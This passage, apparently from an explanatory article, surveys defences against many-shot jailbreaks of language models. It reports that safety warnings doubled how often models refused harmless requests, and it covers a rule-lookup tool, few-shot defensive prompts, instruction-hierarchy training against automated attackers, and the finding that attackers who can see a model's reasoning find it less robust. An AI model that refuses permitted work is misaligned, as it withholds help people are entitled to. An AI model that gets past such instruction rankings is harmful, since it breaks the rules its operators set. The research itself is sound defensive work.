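A one-sentence warning made all three models much safer, but it also at least doubled the share of harmless requests they refused. A company that adds such a warning to every conversation will see more of these refusals even when there is no attack, and many-shot attacks are presumably rare.

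The researchers instead gave the model a tool for looking up a document of 107 safety rules and trained it to use the tool only when a request seemed to call for it. The 4B model then answered 98.9% of harmful requests safely and refused 6.0% of harmless ones, the same refusal rate as before any intervention. These results probably overstate the model's performance somewhat, because a classifier from the same family, Qwen3-Guard, supplied both the training rewards and the final scores.

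Combining a written rule with safe examples may not help either. In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) distinguish prompts that give the model a role, such as being a safe assistant, from prompts that give it the task of responding safely. Adding a few examples raised safety by an average of 2.0% with role prompts and lowered it by 6.6% with task prompts. They argue that the examples reinforce the role but draw attention away from the task. The difference may be real, but their proof about lost attention doesn't explain it. The proof would apply equally to both kinds of prompt, since both appear in the same position and the examples add the same amount of text.

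### Ranking the sources of a prompt

A more selective approach is to train a model to follow a user's text only where it is compatible with the rules set by those above the user. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe this ranking formally. The order is system, developer, user, then results from tools. The model starts with the set of all possible responses and works down the list. If *B*ᵢ₋₁ is the set of responses still allowed and *C*ᵢ is the set that satisfies the next source, then

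*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ, if any response satisfies both; otherwise *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁

If the system prompt forbids help with fraud and the user wants replies in a bank's tone, the model can satisfy both, so it adopts the tone. If the user wants help with fraud, the model ignores that preference because it conflicts with the system prompt. In principle, this keeps useful examples and discards harmful ones.

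Researchers at OpenAI trained GPT-5-Mini on simple tasks of this kind while another model searched for user messages that would make it break the higher rule. A short program graded each answer, so the model couldn't earn rewards by fooling a judge. In some tasks, the model was penalized for refusing needlessly, for instance when the task described a password as not confidential and the user asked for it.

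Resistance to human attackers who adapted to the model's answers rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. With a safety policy in the system prompt, unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. Scores on science and maths questions held steady. However, the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model in ordinary chats fell from 71% to 66%, and a measure of how much users would like its style fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

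It is unclear how well this training protects against many-shot attacks, because its tasks set one instruction against another, whereas a long run of examples may contain no instruction at all. A model could rank explicit instructions perfectly and still take the examples as evidence of how it normally behaves. In Gemini 3.1 Pro, the system message that marked outside text as untrusted evidence did stop harmful examples from affecting unrelated answers, but that test used only a few examples.

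Reasoning before answering should help a model apply such rules, and the model can still use examples. Besides their many-shot experiments, Zaremba and colleagues had 40 people try to make o1-preview break its rules at five levels of reasoning. The attackers needed an average of 11.0 attempts at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest. This benefit depends on keeping the reasoning private. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, more reasoning consistently made models less robust when attackers had access to the intermediate steps.
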